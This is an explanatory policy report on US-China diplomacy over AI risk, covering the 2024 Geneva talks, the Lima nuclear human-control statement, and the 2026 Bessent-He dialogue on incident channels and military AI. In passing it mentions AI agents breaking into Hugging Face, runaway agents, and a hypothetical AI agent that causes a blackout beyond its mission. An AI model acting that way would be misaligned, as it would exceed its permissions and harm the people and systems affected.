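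The agreement on AI was one of three main outcomes at Woodside, alongside the return of military contacts between the two countries and cooperation against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Work on AI was the slowest to start. The two countries' top generals spoke by phone in December, and defence officials met at the Pentagon in January 2024. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok. Sullivan said afterwards that they had made progress towards starting the AI dialogue in the spring, as Magnier reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

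American officials lowered expectations before the Geneva meeting. One told reporters that the delegation wanted to exchange views on AI's technical risks and did not seek a joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). The official also ruled out joint research and said that American technology restrictions were "not up for negotiation". The planned topics were the risks of advanced systems, each country's domestic rules, principles of AI safety, and the role of international governance. Officials would not say whether nuclear weapons would come up. They did say they would raise China's growing military use of AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

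Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* cites a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who said Beijing wanted to strengthen its reputation as a responsible power with a leading role in international governance. Each government could get what it wanted just by attending and stating its position, which may be why neither pressed for more.

### The Geneva meeting

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. The American chairs were Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore think tank RSIS, notes that all three were mid-level officials.

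The two governments published matching lists of attendees. The American delegates came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

Neither list included a defence ministry or an intelligence service, such as China's Ministry of State Security. CISA, the American network-defence agency, was also missing. The delegations could still discuss attacks on infrastructure in general terms, but the agencies that investigate such attacks were not listed. The Commerce Department was listed, so Chinese officials could complain about American controls on chip exports directly to the department that writes them.

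The governments' choice of chairs suggests they saw the meeting differently. Washington sent technology officials, and Beijing sent the diplomat who manages relations with the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither government put arms-control officials in charge.

No joint statement followed. The table compares the two governments' separate readouts. The American one is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese one is CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the English version that Beijing put on its government website.

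| Subject | Washington's readout | Beijing's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Topics | AI safety and managing risk | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| International rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with no organisation named | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the "main channel" |
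| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The White House did not say what misuse it meant, which could have been hacking, surveillance, military uses or all of them. Beijing's complaint is easier to identify, because Washington had been tightening its controls on advanced chips since 2022. Translations of it vary. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which published the Chinese text alongside its own English version, wrote "restrictions and pressure", which sounds a little milder.

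The disagreement over the United Nations is also about power. Every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and many developing countries agree with China that a few rich states should not write the rules for AI. The United States has done much of its work on AI rules in the Group of Seven, which does not include China. Yet the two countries have supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN, so they can work together there on broad principles.

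Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons, military AI or critical infrastructure in its readout, and neither gave a date for another meeting.

### Accounts from the room

The delegations made little progress on the dangers of AI itself, judging by *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* story. The Chinese officials reportedly treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Their view of the risk was easier to defend in May 2024 than it is now, because no AI agent had yet done anything like the Hugging Face break-in. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

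The Chinese delegation proposed joint research and development on AI, according to China-US Focus. American officials had ruled that out before the meeting. To Beijing, Washington could seem to be asking to discuss the risks of a technology it was trying to stop China from acquiring. Washington had a reason to refuse joint research, because work on civilian AI could also help China's armed forces.

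Sullivan and Hass disagree on how well the Geneva meeting went. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that it brought no significant results, but says the delegations identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He considers the meeting itself an important step. Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome.

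Sullivan has a reason to defend a meeting he helped arrange, and Hass was judging it from outside the government. The readouts support Hass's point about expectations. Poor preparation seems a less convincing explanation, since the governments had spent months preparing and the Americans had announced their limits in advance. The main obstacle was that Beijing most wanted to discuss the restrictions, which Washington would not negotiate. A better agenda might have made the meeting more orderly, but it would not have resolved that disagreement.

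### Why there was no second round

A second round seemed likely for a while. Sullivan met Wang near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and they agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) refers only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Sullivan also raised the subject with Xi on 29 August.

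The Chinese ministry had mentioned the AI talks and a video call between regional military commanders in the same sentence. The commanders held their call within two weeks, but the AI delegations did not meet again under Biden.

Neither government gave a public reason. Part of the reason was that the American election was ten weeks away, and Chinese officials had little cause to open a new round with a team that might soon leave office. Biden's officials were also concentrating on the nuclear statement, which Sullivan says took more than a year to negotiate. Negotiations must therefore have begun before the Geneva meeting, which makes it hard to credit that meeting with the statement, as AI Safety in China does.

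Taiwan is a less likely cause. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to the island. But six weeks later it announced plans for another round of AI talks, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted to stop those in protest too.

### The gap in 2025

Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue. They did not, at least for the first year. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development. In April Camp and Bachman found that the administration had still not said whether it would continue the talks. RSIS had warned eleven months earlier that a second Trump administration might suspend them.

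The Asia Society's analysts attribute the collapse mainly to staffing. Diplomats and NSC officials had run the Geneva channel, and it disappeared along with the State Department envoy's position when the administration changed. A technical agency might have kept it going, they argue. Continuity of staff would probably have helped keep the channel ready for use, but officials still need their president's support to hold talks. The US AI Safety Institute survived the transition as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and no talks followed.

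In July 2025 the two governments each published a plan for the world's AI rules, within days of each other. The American plan included a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China proposed a new global organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. The unofficial talks also continued that year. The Brookings–Tsinghua group met in Munich in February, and the scientists met in Shanghai the same week the two plans came out.

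Beijing said that when Xi met Trump in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, he named AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation, alongside illegal immigration, telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House fact sheet on the meeting covered tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans, and did not mention AI cooperation. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about chips, but that is a trade matter. Neither government reported a discussion of AI's dangers or a decision to restart the Geneva talks.

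People outside the two administrations pressed for the talks to restart. In January 2026 Sullivan called for sustained, senior-level diplomacy on AI risks. The same month Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at the World Economic Forum in Davos for the official dialogue to resume, and in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting, and China announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

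## How is the 2026 dialogue organised?

The 2026 dialogue is part of the trade negotiations between the two countries. It is led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is in charge of trade with the United States. They held a first session in New York on 20 September, which both governments acknowledge. Both then announced another round for November, but no public record confirms that it took place.

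### From Beijing to New York

On 19 May, four days after Trump left Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The White House emphasised other results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 17 May. The heading referred to deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and the text began with a promise of "strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit in the autumn.

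Specialists were divided on what the summit had done for AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said it had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run from Stanford University, expressed less confidence in the new channels. The two governments held their first session on AI four months later. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the negotiators had a recent serious accident to discuss.

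The New York session took place on the first day of the eighth round of trade consultations. The delegations met for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, AFP reported in Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer attended, as did Li Chenggang, whom Beijing had just promoted to a senior trade post. Bessent and He also spoke alone. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of incidents such as security threats, and that they had agreed to meet again.

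The Chinese account was much shorter. It covered the trade talks in some detail, but its only sentence on AI stated that the two teams had held dialogues on related issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, the commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV quoted the ministry as naming Bessent and He as the two leads.

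That wording is compatible with the 2024 Geneva meeting, which diplomats ran, but it restarts the numbering of the meetings at one. Bessent also calls the dialogue new. The delegations in New York therefore had no published list of unfinished business from Geneva.

### The September texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet on the visit late on the last evening, and China announced its version the next day. The American wording below is from the fact sheet as quoted by Berkowitz, and the Chinese wording is from *Urgent* (2026), an English-language bulletin from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

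| Point | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A "dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | An exchange of views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
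| Terminology | The two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | No agreement on terms |

These texts match each other much more closely than the two governments' accounts of Woodside and Geneva did, and both use the phrase "risks and benefits". The phrase seems to suit Beijing better, because Chinese officials can argue that complaints about access to American chips concern the benefits of AI. In return, Washington got the incident channel that Bessent had proposed.

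Accounts differed on which meeting counted as the first. Beijing called the November talks the "next round", which implies that New York was the first, whereas Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as inaugural, citing the US administration. The difference over the November date seems minor, since "by November" would only have allowed the delegations to meet earlier.

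The open disagreement was about the name. On 20 September Bessent had told reporters that the mechanism would be called "the US-China AI dialogue". By the end of the week the White House was using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and saying China had agreed to it. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this. It said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, an Indian newspaper. Two days later, Guo was still calling it an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI".

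For now the two names refer to the same thing, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Most researchers use the word only for systems far more capable than people. If a later administration returned to that meaning, the two texts would cover different incidents. If a criminal used a free AI hacking tool to cause a blackout, that would clearly be an "AI-related incident", but an American lawyer could argue that no superintelligence was involved. A shared definition of an incident would remove the problem, regardless of what the two governments called the dialogue.

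Translation can also hide the difference between the two names. When Bessent used "SI" in a speech in New York in November, the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, translated it as the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

### What each side wants to discuss

Neither government has published an agenda, so the American one can only be inferred from Bessent's remarks. In September he said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, he discussed exchanging methods for testing models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", The Straits Times reported. He also repeated the plan for a direct channel.

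This list covers things to compare and report, and contains no new rules. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An exchange of testing methods fits that position because it doesn't oblige either country to act on what it learns.

The most detailed Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China Central Television. Reporters follow it for signs of Beijing's position in trade disputes. After the New York session, a person connected with the Chinese negotiating team told the account that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which republished the post, gives three topics:

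1. **Types and levels of risk.** The two sides would decide which situations count as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
2. **Rules for reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what should happen if it does not.
3. **A wider setting for the talks.** AI would become part of broader exchanges between the two countries, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for other countries. The post mentions public safety and the damage that deepfakes could do to trust.

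Yuyuan Tantian presented these as realistic directions for progress and did not attribute the list itself to the negotiators. The list is good evidence of what people close to the Chinese side were thinking, but it does not commit Beijing to anything.

The second topic is the most ambitious. According to the account, a reporting system could not rest on spoken promises and needed some constraint on a government that failed to report. Bessent has not publicly proposed anything so strict. The constraint would also bind Beijing, and it is unclear whether Chinese negotiators would accept it or whether the account was describing an ideal.

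The third topic also came up in Geneva. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He called it an important pathway but again said the UN should have the main role, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Bessent's published remarks about the dialogue concern only the two countries.

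Both lists include AI systems that escape control and how to report incidents, so early progress is most likely on these subjects. Neither list includes hacking by the two governments. Bessent was concerned with non-state actors, and Yuyuan Tantian mainly with models that misbehave. The Volt Typhoon campaign against American utilities and the alleged American attack on China's timing centre would both fall outside the agenda, even if the hackers had used AI. The omission may make the talks easier to hold, since neither government admits to these operations.

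Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought federal cooperation might be slow and that California could begin building trust and setting rules on its own. California regulates many of the leading AI companies, but it cannot represent the United States on national security or answer a call from Beijing about a cyberattack.

Along with the channel's staffing and alert threshold, the governments have left unclear what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November. They released matching lists of attendees after Geneva but have not done so for New York. The 2026 talks involve more senior people than the 2024 talks did, but the public knows less about the other participants.

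### Shenzhen

Bessent seems to have planned the next discussion of AI for Shenzhen. On 21 September he told CNBC that senior officials would meet there in about two months to discuss AI's potential risks and ways to communicate about them, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). In his November speech he again said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met in the city on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times (2026), which cited Xinhua. The report does not describe a separate session between AI delegations. Bessent later gave CNBC his account of the understanding on military decisions.

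At the summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", according to VOA, which also quotes his opposition to any "globalist regulation". The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reports that he told a White House press conference that he and Xi had agreed to introduce certain AI safety measures jointly. He did not name the measures in the remarks the newspaper quotes, and no published text lists them, so his statement adds little to what the governments had announced in September.

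### Did the November round take place?

Only Taiwan's UDN has reported a date for the November round. It reported that the two sides had formally confirmed 27 November and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants, partly online. It did not name an official who confirmed the date or quote a statement from either government.

Some of its other details are doubtful. UDN reported that the two sides had agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, although both governments had said November. It also reported that Bessent had confirmed on 10 November that the United States had begun preparing for the new round. He actually said that the two countries had begun a new dialogue at Trump's direction. Sputnik's Chinese version translated "a new dialogue" as "a new round of dialogue", and a similar translation may have misled UDN. But a translation error would not explain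 the date, so UDN may have had a source for it.

By early December, no readout, list of participants or news report of a meeting on 27 November had appeared, and neither government had announced a postponement. It is therefore unclear whether the meeting took place.

The silence is some evidence against it, because China promptly reported another meeting held under the same trade structure. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to set up a trade council, which began work in late September. Its agriculture working group first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry published an account the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The ministry publicised this meeting even though its account announced no specific agreements, so it would presumably have publicised an AI meeting too.

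The date was also awkward, because it fell the day after Thanksgiving, when many American officials are on holiday, and two days after Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China. The delegations may have postponed the round, or the governments may have treated the discussions in Shenzhen as the November meeting. Either seems more likely than a full session that neither government disclosed, but there is no direct evidence for any of the three.

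### Trade officials in charge

Bessent and He Lifeng can get decisions from their presidents quickly. Bessent says he is acting on Trump's instructions, and He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body below its Standing Committee. The officials who chaired the Geneva meeting were several ranks lower. In New York Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of incidents, and within six days both had announced a channel for doing so. Officials may have prepared the idea in advance, but this was still quick compared with the work on the 2024 nuclear statement.

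The trade talks also have staff and a timetable. The two teams had held seven earlier rounds, and their meetings help prepare for the summits. Adding AI to an existing agenda is much easier than persuading two foreign ministries to start a new series of talks, especially when the presidents have planned to meet several times in one year.

The drawback is that Bessent and He also negotiate tariffs. In New York their agenda included mutual tariff cuts, the new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the truce that has held back further trade restrictions. The governments extended that truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue would lose its chairmen and its scheduled meetings, even if neither government had a complaint about AI.

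Beijing already ties other measures to the truce. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that this date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal. The AI dialogue has no expiry date, but either government could threaten to stop attending unless it gets concessions on trade.

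The Treasury has a further difficulty as host, because it also penalises Chinese AI companies. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that the Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over accusations of stealing trade secrets, which the ministry called baseless, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026). The ministry also objected to new limits on remote access to computing power. The Treasury administers American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology as well. Bessent may therefore have to ask Chinese officials for information about a model while his department is punishing the company that made it.

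Chinese officials may see an advantage in this, because Bessent has some power over the technology restrictions that dominated their complaints in Geneva. That gives He a reason to keep attending. Bessent's role could also bring back the mismatch from Geneva, with one delegation asking about runaway AI agents and the other about chips.

So far the trade disputes have not stopped the two sides from meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the US Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access to chips, and the minerals suspension was extended eight days after the rule. The tariff announcement came later, so an AI round on 27 November would have been a better test. If the delegations did postpone that round, the tariffs are an obvious possible reason, although the holiday would be a simpler one.

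Military expertise is less evident in this arrangement. The four officials AFP named in New York all work on trade or finance. Others may have been present, but neither government has said that defence officials took part. The Treasury knows something about critical infrastructure because it leads the US government's work with banks on cybersecurity and imposes sanctions on foreign hackers, but it has no comparable role in weapons or military command.

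The two militaries hold separate talks, which have also grown. In September Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. According to The Korea Times, talks at that level had been frozen for two years. CBS News reported that the presidents also agreed at the Washington summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. The governments announced this separately from the AI channel and have not explained how a warning that reached the Treasury would get to a commander watching the same incident on a military network.

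### Miami

The next obvious occasion for the dialogue is the Group of 20 summit on 14 and 15 December. Trump is hosting it at Doral, near Miami, and expects to meet Xi there for the fourth time since May, according to an AP story in Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. By the summer, Washington was already planning for that meeting and treating the summit mainly as a setting for it, according to sources cited in Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*.

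Trade dominated the preparations in early December. Washington accused Beijing of failing to make rare earths easier for American companies to buy, and Beijing objected to an American warning about the risks of doing business in China, according to Sky News Arabia. The truce was due to expire less than four weeks after the summit. On 4 December He Lifeng met Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and said that the two countries would keep using the trade consultations to settle their differences, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, whose account does not mention AI. Bessent and He could hold another AI session in Miami if they both attend, but neither government had announced one.

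## What have the two sides agreed about military uses of AI?

The firmest agreement covers nuclear weapons. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, both governments published a sentence saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent says Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding on military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but neither government has published any such understanding.

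### The Lima statement

The two sides issued no joint text in Lima. The American wording comes from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts within four hours on 17 November. The shorter is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and the longer, from the ministry's spokesperson, is *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

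| Subject | White House | Beijing, 8.28 am | Beijing, 12.04 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | The presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | They "stressed the need to maintain human control" | They "affirmed the need to maintain human control" |
| Other military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Develop it with "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
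| AI risks in general | Address them and improve AI safety | Not mentioned | Deal with them and make AI safer |

The spokesperson presented the longer account as extra context and did not explain why the earlier one left out AI's risks. But by midday, the two governments' wording matched closely on all three subjects.

The Chinese sentence on nuclear weapons, as published on People's Daily Online, is slightly ambiguous. It can mean that the presidents would maintain human control of the decision to use the weapons, or that they would maintain the decision to have humans control the weapons' use. The ministry's and the White House's English versions both follow the first meaning. Both meanings rule out a machine that launches the weapons on its own.

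The presidents did not agree on shared wording about critical infrastructure. The White House said Biden had raised deep concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian systems, while Beijing said Xi had replied that there was no evidence for the "irrational claim". Neither government linked this dispute to the passage on AI.

### How it was negotiated

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said little in Lima about how China came to agree. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, since it had refused to sign a document with a similar rule at a summit in Seoul two months earlier. Sullivan replied that the two governments now had an agreement they did not have at Woodside in 2023, and he left Beijing to explain its own decision. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered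 nukes* (2024) reports that the agreement followed months of Chinese resistance.

The narrower wording in Lima may have helped Beijing agree. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul document used the same phrase, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Beijing may also have preferred an understanding with Washington alone to a document drafted largely by American allies. Without the negotiating drafts, it is impossible to say which mattered more.

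Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and that the statement's aim was to "start somewhere". He worried about the long-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on almost anything about either technology. He also said he had no assurance that Trump's team would carry the agreement forward.

The promise required very little change from either government, because each already left the decision to people. It is mainly useful as a starting point for talks on harder subjects. By early December 2026, they had announced no further agreement on AI in nuclear command.

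### What the nuclear sentence leaves open

Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, sensors detect signs of a possible attack, officers judge whether the warning is real, and advisers present a set of options. After the decision, the armed forces have to confirm that the order is genuine and get it to the crews. The Lima sentence clearly covers the leader's decision, but AI could affect every other step.

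Early warning is the most worrying of these. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Under the Lima wording, a country could replace an officer like Petrov with an AI model as long as its leader still made the final decision. The model might be better at spotting false alarms, but there have been very few real crises to train or test it on, and a leader with only minutes to decide would find it hard to overrule the model.

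That time pressure may be increasing in China. The Pentagon has reported that China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. Its leaders would then depend much more on the warning system than they would under a policy of absorbing an attack before retaliating.

The statement also permits AI to advise on targets. For example, a model could rank ten possible responses, and an aide could show the president only the top three. If the most limited response ranked fourth, the president would still make the decision, but without seeing that option.

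Armed forces may also use AI to detect intruders on their command networks and cut off infected computers. If the software misclassified a burst of urgent traffic as an attack, it could isolate a missile base just as headquarters was trying to order it to stand down. In Lima, neither president promised to keep AI-assisted hackers out of the other's nuclear command networks, although such an intrusion could weaken the human control they had both endorsed.

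The 2022 promise would have covered more of this, because "informing" a decision plausibly includes early warning and advice on targets, and "executing" it includes communications.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent described the understanding to CNBC on 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen. He put it in three ways, according to a Reuters report on the news site AsiaOne:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes;
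- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises differ in scope. One covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, including a decision to fire a single missile. Another covers only major actions, but might apply for as long as they last. The third covers the launch of a major operation, and could allow AI to run it afterwards.

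Trump's account was vaguer. He told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have at least minimal limits on AI, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions. He did not mention military decisions in the remarks HK01 quotes.

The Chinese account has nothing specific on military AI either. Global Times reported that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control, which could include AI in weapons. But he had said nearly the same thing at the White House on 24 September, when he said AI's development must always be under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*. His Shenzhen remark therefore does little to confirm a new agreement on military decisions.

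The lack of any written version, which VOA pointed out, is notable because both governments had put the incident channel in writing in September.

Trump and Xi also issued a written "peace declaration" in Shenzhen with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. It repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the dialogue had no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Greek newspaper Ta Nea lists four points from the declaration, none of which concerns AI. The dialogue could eventually cover AI in nuclear command, but it would also involve Russia.

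The evidence suggests that Trump and Xi discussed AI and both favoured some form of human control. Bessent's account is reasonable evidence that military use came up, since he leads the American side of the AI dialogue. But it doesn't establish that Xi accepted the limit on "major military actions", let alone that China is obliged to observe it. Beijing may think its general phrase covers Bessent's point, or it may have agreed to less than he described.

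### What "a human involved" could mean

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Much depends on whether the human must approve an operation before it starts, must approve each strike, or can only stop the system. The table applies these possibilities to an automated missile defence on a warship and to a swarm of attack drones.

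| What the person does | Missile defence | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the operation | The captain switches on automatic mode, and the system then chooses when to fire | A commander approves the area and types of target, and the drones choose among them |
| Approves each strike | A crew member authorises every interceptor | An operator confirms every target |
| Can stop the system | A crew member can switch it off | An operator can recall the drones |

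Requiring a human to approve the operation is the easiest rule to follow, because armed forces already expect a commander to order an attack. It would still forbid a machine from starting a war without orders. But the commander might give that approval hours before the strike. If a commander ordered a swarm of drones to destroy air-defence radars in a coastal district, and one drone mistook a hospital's communications mast for a radar, a human would still have been "involved".

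Having people approve each strike gives them much more control, but it could defeat the purpose of an automatic defence. A supersonic missile flying just above the waves may appear on a ship's radar less than a minute before impact. If several arrive together, the crew may not have time to consider each one. A swarm that attacked 100 targets in ten minutes would leave a single operator six seconds for each. It would also need a radio link that the enemy had not jammed.

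A person's approval does not guarantee good judgement either. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and British investigators found that the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The operators made the final decision, but they had very little information with which to check the system's classification.

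Being able to stop the system helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. With missile defence, an officer could prevent a second shot at an airliner but probably not the first. A swarm is harder to stop because jamming may block the recall order. Its designers could make the drones abandon the mission when they lose contact, but then the enemy could defeat them with a jammer. If the drones carried on instead, a commander could not recall them during jamming, when it might be necessary.

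A useful agreement would probably set different rules for different weapons. For example, a crew could let a ship's defences fire automatically at missiles but would have to approve any shot at a crewed aircraft. For a drone swarm, the two governments might limit where and for how long it could operate and what types of target it could attack, and require the drones to shut down when the time ran out. The published accounts of Shenzhen don't go into this detail. Checking that the other government had followed such rules would be a separate problem.

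### What "major" leaves out

The word "major" could refer to an operation's size, target or consequences. A night of air strikes on mainland China would be major by any of these tests. An unmanned boat firing on a coastguard vessel in the South China Sea might be a harder case. The boat's owner might call that a minor local action, but it could start the kind of crisis the understanding is presumably meant to prevent.

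Defensive systems may fall outside the limit, because armed forces don't usually describe shooting down an incoming missile as launching an operation. Both governments would want this exception, since ships and bases need automatic defences. But shooting down an aircraft by mistake could be as dangerous as an attack somebody ordered.

For critical infrastructure, the most relevant uncertainty is whether a cyberattack counts as a major military action. One that blacked out a region during a war might well count, but gaining access to a power company's network for later use probably would not. If an AI agent was sent in only to gain access but then caused a blackout, the government that sent it could say a person had been involved from the start.

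### American policy

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The provision, which also covers the validation of messages from commanders, is more specific about orders and communications than the Lima sentence, but it is only a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

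Guidance issued with Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI set a more detailed restriction, barring agencies from removing people from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its guidance in June 2026, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), which lists "steerable and controllable" systems among the new policy's aims. The 2024 law still stands, because a president cannot repeal a law by memorandum.

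For other weapons, the main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used, but does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from fast or mass attacks.

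Trump ordered an update to the directive in a memo on 5 June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2023 version remains in force until a new one replaces it. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that even specialists cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, an old dispute that the update will have to address.

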